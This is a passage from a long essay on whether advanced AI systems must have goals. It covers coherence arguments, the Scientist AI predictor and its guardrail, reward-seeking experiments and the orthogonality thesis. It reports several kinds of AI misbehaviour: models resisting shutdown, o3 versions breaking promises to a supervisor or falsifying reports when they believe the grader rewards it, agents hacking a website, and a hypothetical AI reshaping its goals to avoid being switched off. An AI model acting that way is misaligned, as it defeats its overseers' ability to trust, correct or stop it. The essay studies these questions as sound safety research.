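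Coherence arguments describe how an agent should pursue preferences it already has. Shah says that no such argument shows an agent must have preferences in the first place. A programmer can write software that selects actions without rating their consequences, however intelligent the software is. Shah still expects superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, but for economic reasons rather than because a theorem requires it, so people can choose to build them differently.

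### Long tasks and wanting

Soares reached a stronger conclusion in 2023 without using the theorem. Suppose an AI has to run a biology research programme of ten successive experiments, each with four possible results. A plan written in advance would have to cover $4^{10}$ (more than a million) sequences of results, and real research has far more than ten steps. So a system that succeeds has to notice each surprise as it comes, find a way around it and continue toward the same goal, because a system that changed goals at every setback would seldom finish anything.

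This is what Soares means by "wanting". On that definition, succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same thing as wanting, and Soares grants that this is close to a tautology. Wanting also comes in degrees. A chess program shows a little of it, because it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing when someone tips over the board.

The critic who accused Soares of switching between two senses of "want" had in mind a planner that answers one question at a time. For example, a laboratory manager might type in the previous night's results every morning and ask for the best next step toward a malaria vaccine. The laboratory might pursue the vaccine this way for two years and succeed, but the planner would not have that goal itself. If the manager had asked about dengue on day 300, the planner would have answered that question without objecting to the change.

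One answer is that the planner can be part of a larger machine that pursues a goal. If a short program replaces the manager, keeps asking the planner about malaria and carries out the answers, the combined machine steers toward the vaccine. A harder task requires it to clear more obstacles without help, and it could treat a person who tries to change the task as another obstacle. That is a fair worry about some machines, but if the program asks the manager every morning which disease to work on, the machine is just as competent and the manager can still redirect it.

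Recent systems fit Soares's description better than those of 2023 did. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven translation of a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks. A job of that size requires returning to the same target many times after something breaks. In Soares's sense the system wanted the translation, but a person had chosen that target and could have chosen another. Ability at long tasks is therefore good evidence that something in the setup is steering toward a target, but much weaker evidence about who can change the target. Soares also expects the target to differ from the one developers trained for, which is a separate, empirical claim.

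### Instructions, mice and measurement

Fortnow thinks it is a mistake to say that computers want things. *Computers Don't Want* describes a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions as it reads its input and memory and writes its output. These machines can behave in very complex ways. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have some interesting property. Fortnow warns that people who can't follow what a program does are tempted to explain it with desires, and that not understanding a program is no evidence that it has desires.

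Several readers replied that the argument seems to apply to brains too. If neurons also follow simple rules, then either people don't want anything or wanting can arise from following rules. "It only follows instructions" and "it steers toward an outcome" may both be true of the same machine, at different levels of description. Rice's theorem also implies that no general method can determine from any program's code whether it will ever do harm. Engineers can still prove that particular programs never will, if they wrote them with the proof in mind.

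Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can objectively measure the degree to which a machine wants something. They give the example of two mice in a maze. If the first mouse turns away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to mislead the second. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The standard measure avoids this calculation by assuming that the mouse is the only decision-maker, an assumption that fails for an AI that deals with people and other AIs.

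Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realize the same goal in so many ways that the weights carry no recognizable mark of it. The experiment seems too small to support that conclusion. The networks only sorted data points into groups, and none of them had to plan or get around an obstacle. A goal might also show up in what a network does while it runs, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* looks for it there.

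They suggest putting systems into realistic simulations, where mistakes do no real harm, and watching how the systems behave. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful as rough tools. If they are right, the claim that every superintelligence has goals is too vague to prove or refute. But researchers can still test whether a system finds another route when its path is blocked, or takes up a new task when given one halfway through.

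### Oracles and tools

As a practical response, some researchers propose building oracles, systems that only answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Shah also mentions a looser arrangement in which one service spends an hour on a plan, and another spends an hour on the plan's next step and then leaves instructions for whatever follows. Neither service optimizes anything over the long term.

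Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligent oracle is possible in theory, but they warn that it might still influence the world. Suppose developers reward an oracle for the accuracy of its published forecasts, and it announces that a certain bank will fail. Customers withdraw their money, the bank fails, and the oracle receives its reward. Although nobody gave it a goal about banks, the oracle has an incentive to publish forecasts that make themselves true and to steer its users toward questions with predictable answers. Genewein and colleagues therefore count an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent, though one with few ways to act.

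### How the Scientist AI would stay a predictor

The Scientist AI, a design from the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is meant to remove this incentive. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave a formal safety argument for its predictor. Developers would record nearly all of the training text as claims that someone made, with the source and date. A page asserting that the Earth accelerates upward would become "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that...", which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter as plain facts. The sentence "I don't want anyone to switch me off" would be recorded as something somebody wrote. The predictor's task would then be to explain why people wrote what they did, instead of imitating them as an ordinary language model does.

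Next, the predictor learns to estimate what lies behind the records. For each claim, it has to consider whether the claim itself is true, as one possible explanation of why someone made it. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, written $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ holds the probabilities it starts from and $D_n$ is the fixed set of $n$ records. Suppose one bridge in ten is closed on a given day. When a bridge is closed, somebody posts a warning 80 percent of the time, and when it is open, somebody posts a mistaken warning 5 percent of the time. Given a warning, the probability that the bridge is closed is

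$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

A system that imitates people would tend to repeat that the bridge is closed, while this predictor would give a probability of 64 percent. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every question, so training only brings the predictor closer to it. A second component, the Explainer, helps by suggesting hidden facts to consider. People could read its suggestions alongside the answer.

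What happens after the predictor gives an answer never affects its score in that training run. If drivers read the 64 percent, take another road and cause a jam there, the score stays the same. Developers also must not choose between versions based on what happened after release. A record of the jam can go into a later data set for a new predictor, like any other fact. The predictor can still forecast what its own answers would cause, but training never favours a version because it would bring about better results.

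Bengio and colleagues also state this idea mathematically, as a symmetry. If we swap future events that are equally likely given the past, a predictor with no preference about the future should swap its answers in the same way. They give the example of a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where the published forecasts affect its next move. The symmetry condition excludes a predictor that steers the marker toward +5 from both sides, because that treats left and right differently. They list as a limitation that it doesn't exclude a predictor that steers the marker toward 0, since 0 is its own mirror image.

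Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. People name a harmful event $H$, and the system compares the predicted odds of $H$ if it releases the answer with the odds if it withholds it:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, and the logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from one in 1,000 to one in 100, $\Delta$ is about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

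### What the safety bound assumes

A predictor could still go wrong on the way to its target, so the paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one. "Dangerous" means that, even behind the guardrail, the predictor would raise the odds of $H$ by more than a set limit. The bound is

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The randomly generated predictors that training could start from can be grouped by how closely they match the posterior, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. Training can multiply that share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. If at most one in a trillion predictors in any group is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a billion.

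Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm takes many errors in the same direction. They imagine a predictor guarding a mental health chatbot, where harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only to convey the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But if a single false belief about vulnerable people caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as one in 100. They expect such a belief to conflict with other evidence and make the predictor less accurate, which is plausible, but they haven't shown it for any particular harm.

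The proof is short if one assumes a limit on how far training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors. The hard part is showing that the share and the limit are both small, since nobody can compute either directly. Researchers could refute a proposed value by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but finding none would not confirm it. The argument also depends on the honest posterior being safe behind the guardrail, on nobody having rigged the data, and on withholding an answer being the cautious choice, which it may not be if a hospital is waiting for that answer.

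Besides honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, the paper leaves several problems for later work, including queries crafted to fool the system, predictors that influence one another, and how to choose the right $H$. A predictor might also hold knowledge in its weights that it can't express in words, a problem the design only partly solves. The argument doesn't cover today's language models, because the paper's predictor doesn't start from one.

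### Putting a goal back in

Even if the predictor works as intended, people may turn it into an agent. A company that wants a new drug would like a system that also runs the experiments, and a rival developer that sells one will probably win the contract. Genewein and colleagues expect the most influential systems to be autonomous agents, because human supervision is slow and expensive. A reader of Shah's essay similarly argued that alternatives to goal-directed AI have to be both safe and efficient, and that competition may push them back toward agents. Shah replied that a risk of catastrophe makes a system less efficient, but that people might build it anyway because they underestimate the risk or are in a race.

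Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about competitiveness by separating the part that acts from the part that has to be honest. Ordinary program code around the predictor can search databases, run simulations and choose actions, while the predictor only estimates what would happen. The goal is then written in code that people can read and audit, whereas in a trained agent it might be hidden among billions of weights. The proposal lets the code use outside tools to improve an answer but bars developers from training the predictor on the effects of using them. Designing a full agent of this kind is beyond the paper's scope.

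This would make goals much easier to find, but they may still be terrible. A ten-line program could use the predictor to find which available action would leave the universe quietest, take that action, and repeat. An auditor could understand the program in a minute, but unless the auditor or the guardrail stopped it, it would be the AI in the speculation.

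## Whether trained AI systems are left without goals

Developers of a language model start with a network of billions of random numbers, called weights, and a program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The model has no utility table, and its developers may never write down a goal, but the adjustments favour some outputs over others, and the result can work like a goal.

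### How training leaves a tendency behind

In the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it written by people who wanted something. If a sailor in a story is trapped in a flooding cabin, a good predictor has to continue with the sailor trying to get out, so the network learns how someone who wants to live talks and acts. Knowing this is different from wanting to live, but developers then turn the predictor into an assistant that acts on what it writes. When that assistant faces replacement, it may write that it tries to survive, as it would for the sailor, and then act on it. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which models resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished.

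Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The network attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the program adjusts the weights. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the score, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. A high score therefore makes the network more likely to act the same way in similar situations, even if nothing in the network represents the score.

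The score also can't distinguish between two tendencies that earn the same amount. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Throughout training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, although nobody had chosen that tendency.

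Some people object that the goal of any software belongs to its operator. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts this for calculators and compilers but finds it less and less useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also mentions the July 2026 hacking of the AI website Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of breaking into the site. Another AI agent, rather than a human, had given them that goal.

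Developers normally choose what to reward, even if they don't foresee what the network will learn from it. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment without that choice. After each answer, a program asked a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, without providing any criteria, and then trained the model on that reward. Zhong ran this training 60 times, using one wording of the reward request in half the runs and a second wording in the other half. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

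The 60 runs produced very different models. One wrote that it loved the universe, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and one produced hyphenated word salad. Another learned to state that its answer deserved full marks. Small random differences early in a run probably grew, because each model was grading answers that its own earlier grades had shaped. This was a toy project with a very small model, and many of the trained models would say yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings are weak evidence. But the project comes close to training without a goal, and it didn't produce indifferent models.

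### Models with no task

Larger models also show habits when nobody gives them a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The models could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Whenever a model finished a reply, the program restarted it with its earlier messages and thoughts. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten of these cycles per run.

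In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. One o3 agent outlined what it knew about how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code and found four bugs. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. In the other seven runs, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

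The outcome depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and o3, produced projects, and all three Opus runs produced philosophy. Only Grok's runs included all three outcomes.

Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other as part of the testing for its Claude 4 system card, a safety report published in May 2025. The copies had minimal instructions, for example that they had complete freedom. In nearly all the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They grew increasingly grateful to each other, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations featured cosmic unity, spiritual language and strings of emoji. Some ended with the copies exchanging blank or almost blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations drift into from many starting points, and reported that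 it had not trained the model to do this.

Those blank messages are the closest these experiments came to an AI that seeks quiet, but the resemblance is weak, because the copies stopped talking without showing any interest in making anything else stop. Each copy probably answered the other's tone with a slightly stronger version of it, so a mild leaning toward warmth and spirituality built up over thirty turns. Plenty of human writing about meditation also ends in silence.

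Tests like these support only limited conclusions, because a language model computes only when a program sends it text, and its developers have trained it to respond. Szeider's prompt also described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so a model that wrote an essay on ants was largely following instructions. The model also had little opportunity to do nothing, since the program restarted it after every reply.

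The tests do show that trained models have default behavior, which determines what they do when their instructions don't. A tie-breaking rule does the same for an indifferent planner, but a model's default comes from training and can be as elaborate as a ten-cycle research project.

Szeider reports that no agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is reassuring about those models in that setting, but they had only a notebook and a message box, so they couldn't have done much damage. What a model writes about itself is also poor evidence of what it is like. When Szeider had all six models continue the same 18 histories and rate the agent's inner experience from 1 to 10, ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9, depending on the model.

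### Steady preferences and scattered errors

An AI system's default behavior when idle should count as a goal only if the same tendency appears across many situations. Researchers have found evidence both for and against such consistency.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many pairs drawn from a list of 500. They then looked for a single set of numbers that would predict the answers. In their model, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

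$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that utility from one occasion to the next, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the average utility of $x$ is 1 higher than that of the alternative and both variances are 0.5, the model picks $x$ about 84 percent of the time. For an indifferent agent, all the averages would be equal, so it would pick each option in a pair half the time.

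Larger models' choices fitted a single scale better and seldom went in circles the way Ana's did with her three tickets. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the triples the researchers checked formed a circle. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

This is better evidence than a utility function over whole histories, which can fit even a twitching robot arm. These utilities are about the world, and the answers could easily have failed to fit them. But these are answers to a questionnaire, and a model that consistently states a preference for one outcome may do nothing to bring it about. The 60 percent figure also means that many choices went some other way.

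*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, looks at how models fail. It splits a model's errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14, as if aiming at the wrong target, has a squared error of 16. All of that error is bias, so the model's incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, as if unable to aim consistently, also has an average squared error of 16. Its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

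Hägele and colleagues gave models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, repeating each many times. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but less coherent in several settings. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

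The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model must maintain an aim through a long programming task but not to answer a short question about which outcome is better. A person with firm opinions can also mismanage a long project. Incoherence is also only the share of error due to variance. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent while its total error falls by four fifths. So a model can become more incoherent while getting better at everything, including at whatever it steers toward. The incoherence finding still matters for the speculation about emptying the universe, because that plan would require the same aim over an enormous number of steps.

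### Sensitivity to what the grader wants

Perhaps the best candidate for a goal that training leaves behind is a high score. A model may learn to work out what its grader will reward and then do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of reward-seeking without reward hacking, in which a model could cheat on a programming test but solves the problem honestly because it expects the grader to notice cheating.

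The example also shows why reward-seeking is hard to detect. A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers stating, for instance, that the grader prefers one style of programming. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a model might recognize it as a test.

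The researchers first taught each model the preference of only one authority, and the results were ambiguous. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader wants A and the leadership wants B, and taught another copy the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies do A shows which authority the model tends to follow.

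They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during its reinforcement learning and without any safety training. In the most striking test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it can't finish its programming task without it. The percentages are how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
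|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any invented documents, so the documents about honesty were the ones that changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

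On average over 14 programming tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version again sided with the grader more than the early version did. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. If this were simply because later versions absorb documents better, they should also have reacted more strongly to other conflicts, such as those between users and European law, but those results changed comparatively little.

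A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Not every model trained this way behaves like o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Olmo result unless the effect depends on how much reinforcement learning a model gets, or what kind.

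### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 practice attempts. If every attempt is at the same game, a habit that suits that game, such as running to the right, can earn reward 100,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 10,000 different tasks, a habit that suits only one task can earn reward just ten times. The strategy "work out what the grader wants and do it" can earn reward on every attempt in both cases. It may be rare and slow at first, but when the tasks are varied, no single-task habit is rewarded often enough to compete with it.

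Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a framework for testing arguments of this kind, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, where researchers had mostly relied on verbal arguments. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it starts out very unlikely.

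The same argument applies to other strategies that could earn reward on every task. "Work out what the user wants and do it" would do so if the grader always agreed with the user. It loses to reward-seeking only where the two disagree, so its disadvantage depends largely on how often graders make mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* counts reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. One countermeasure is to tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that a model trying to follow instructions can score as well as one seeking reward.

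Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a certain kind of input. A model might think about graders when it writes code but hardly at all in conversation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", although it increasingly resembles an effort to score well. This seems to fit the evidence as a whole. Today's models have real leanings, some of which nobody chose, but it would be an overstatement to say that any of them pursues one goal everywhere.

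None of these studies reports a model with the goal of an empty or silent universe, though none looked for one. Reward-seeking suggests how such a model might arise. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker's target is undefined when no grader is apparent. Its behaviour then depends on whatever else it learned or on a grader it imagines. If it believed that a grader was scoring it on silence, it would have a reason to make things quiet, but only as far as it expected the grader to notice.

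## The thesis that intelligence and final goals are independent

The language models in these studies had picked up leanings that nobody chose, but none of the models was close to superintelligence. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, even one as pointless as an empty universe. Many people expect that a far more intelligent AI would drop such a goal once it understood why people care about living things, but under the thesis nobody can count on this.

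### Possible, easy and likely

Bostrom writes that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal, because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong grants that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes it twenty years to look up. The goal of an empty universe is short and doesn't mention the agent, so none of these exceptions applies to it.

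The thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence might still find it hard to give it a goal of their choosing. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment theory, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, some possible agent pursues a given goal. In the strong form, such an agent needs no special twist or defect, and its only difficulty in pursuing the goal is how hard the goal itself is to achieve. For example, nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so an agent that wanted this would fail however well it was built.

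Both forms cover the whole range of possible designs, but a particular design may allow fewer goals. Arbital gives the example of a computable version of the ideal agent AIXI, which can only have goals about its own input, such as a reward signal, so its designers couldn't easily give it the goal of making diamonds exist. By the same reasoning, it could have the goal of receiving no sound through its microphones, but not the goal of making the universe silent.

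Such agents may be possible but very unlikely, just as a shuffled deck of cards can come out in perfect order but almost never does. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the claim about possibility and then proceed as if they had shown that intelligence and motives will be almost unrelated in practice. The criticism is fair where writers do this.

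### Whether having no goal counts

The thesis pairs levels of intelligence with goals, but it's unclear whether it covers agents with no goals. A common definition, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, makes intelligence an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Armstrong treats "intelligent" and "efficient" as synonyms. He assumes that his agents have goals, by which he means that they reach similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream in all circumstances, then ice cream is among its goals.

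Under definitions like these, a mind without goals has nothing to be efficient at, so its intelligence is undefined rather than low. Similarly, nobody can say how accurate an archer is if the archer has never aimed at anything.

A system with no goals may still be intelligent under Bostrom's looser definition, which describes abilities, such as planning, that a system can have without using them for any purpose of its own. If a chess program scores every result at zero, a tester could still measure its skill by temporarily giving it normal scores. A superintelligence with no goals makes sense in the same way, as a system that would outperform everyone at any goal someone gave it.

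An indifferent agent also fits the thesis, because a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value is still a utility function. But the thesis doesn't help predict what such an agent would do. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) ask whether a superintelligent AI could lack motivation altogether and whether it would threaten humanity if it did, but they leave both questions open. The answer to the second depends on the tie-breaking rule the agent uses to choose between actions it values equally.

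### Why almost any goal would do

The oldest argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A person who knows that it's raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Hume concluded that it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If he was right, a superintelligence that started without desires wouldn't acquire any just by learning facts.

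Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. A strong enough standing desire could outweigh those beliefs, or a very intelligent system might never form them.

Armstrong instead argues by construction. AIXI maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, so it could pursue any goal that people can measure and reward. No physical machine could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a being with the same impossible resources that tries to design the best real machine for pursuing some goal G. Such a being couldn't exist, but if it could succeed at this task, then a highly intelligent machine with goal G is possible in our universe.

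Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have goal G must therefore believe that this designer would fail, that a human society would fail even if it spent a million years and enormous resources on the task, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and for most goals they are. He is more cautious about machines that people could actually build. If an AI has a separate utility function, its engineers can replace it, but neural networks don't have such a part. For neural networks, he defends only the weaker conclusion that high intelligence constrains goals very little, and he doesn't claim to have proved it.

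Arbital has a simpler argument. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would know to look for iron, build factories, and eat lunch so they could keep working. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, and the answer is the same whether the planner wants money or paperclips. So a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could know everything a paid manufacturer knows and plan equally well. The same is true of a machine that wanted a vacuum for its own sake. Engineers already pump almost all the air out of particle accelerators because physicists need a vacuum there, and the machine could use the same pumps.

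Someone who argues only from the huge number of possible minds could also argue that some of them believe 2 + 2 = 5, and Arbital accepts this as an objection. The objection is weaker against the argument from payment, because a mind with false arithmetic would miscalculate the load on its bridges, while a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needn't get any fact wrong.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano still thought 99 percent confidence in the thesis was far too high. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, he suggested that powerful practical systems might be able to keep only some kinds of goals. The entry mentions the possibility that only goals about a system's own sense data are stable, because training can properly supervise only those. This would rule out an AI whose final goal is an empty universe. It might also rule out one whose final goal is human flourishing, so Christiano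 regards most ways for the thesis to fail as bad news.

### Reflecting on a goal

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But they argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and in people this includes the ability to consider whether an end is worth pursuing.

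Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that realizes it could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, or by killing everyone. To realize this, the program must already be able to reason about much more than the game. They see no reason why it could not also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the program could certainly have that thought, but would judge any new goal by the number of games it expects to win. It would therefore usually keep the old goal, just as Tarsney's paperclip machine would. Häggström also points out that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to accept it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is green cheese, but its intelligence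 stops it from believing so. If "better" means "more games won" to the Go program, then "sparing everyone is better, all else being equal" is false in its terms, and the program overlooks nothing when it rejects the claim.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that wants paperclips couldn't rise above that narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so must have had a different goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later conceded that this answer is a bit circular, since it assumes that fixed final goals are possible, which is part of what the critics doubt. Müller and Cannon are also right that people sometimes revise their deepest aims, but this doesn't show that every intelligent mind must do so.

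Even an AI with a fixed final goal may have a reason to change it when it deals with others. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice expects it to break the promise, because giving her the reward afterward would only be a loss to the AI. Suppose her help is worth ten paperclips to the AI and the reward uses up three. The AI then gains seven paperclips, instead of none, if it persuades Alice to help by visibly rewriting its utility function so that it would hate to break the promise.

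An AI's intelligence would partly determine how it rewrites itself, and so would affect its final goals. In a fierce contest among equals, Miller and colleagues expect almost all the survivors to end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to bargaining and survival. They also say that the full thesis holds for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, because it doesn't need to win over anyone else. An AI able to strip the universe of matter would presumably be that powerful, but it might have started out weaker. In the story that opens their paper, a weak AI that wants paperclips changes its goals to give real weight to its programmers' wishes so that they will leave it running. It therefore no longer wants to turn the programmers into paperclips by the time it is able to.

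### Moral knowledge and moral motives

Many philosophers are moral realists, who think that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. A realist might expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths much as it discovers mathematical ones, and then to act on them. Häggström points out that this assumes that moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them would compel it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

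The first two assumptions are fairly popular, and the third has many supporters. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41 percent toward moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it.

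Dung argues that even strong internalism offers no protection. A professor might write excellent papers on our duties to others and feel no pull to fulfil any of them. An internalist can accept this, adding only that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, a superintelligence might state that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. The internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting". Dung's argument works because internalism is a view about what to call a moral judgement, so it can't be used to predict what a machine will do.

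A more modest objection is that moral learning and other learning support each other. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If Railton is right, highly intelligent systems would tend to become sensitive to moral considerations too, though exceptions would remain possible. Dung answers that a system can reason superbly about morality without caring about it, and that reinforcement learning can make systems skilled at collecting almost any reward. A video-game program, for example, may circle forever to pick up points. This is decent evidence, but a system's reward doesn't always become its goal. The coin-collecting agent learned to run right instead. Dung leaves open whether developers would have such a wide choice of rewards when training abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

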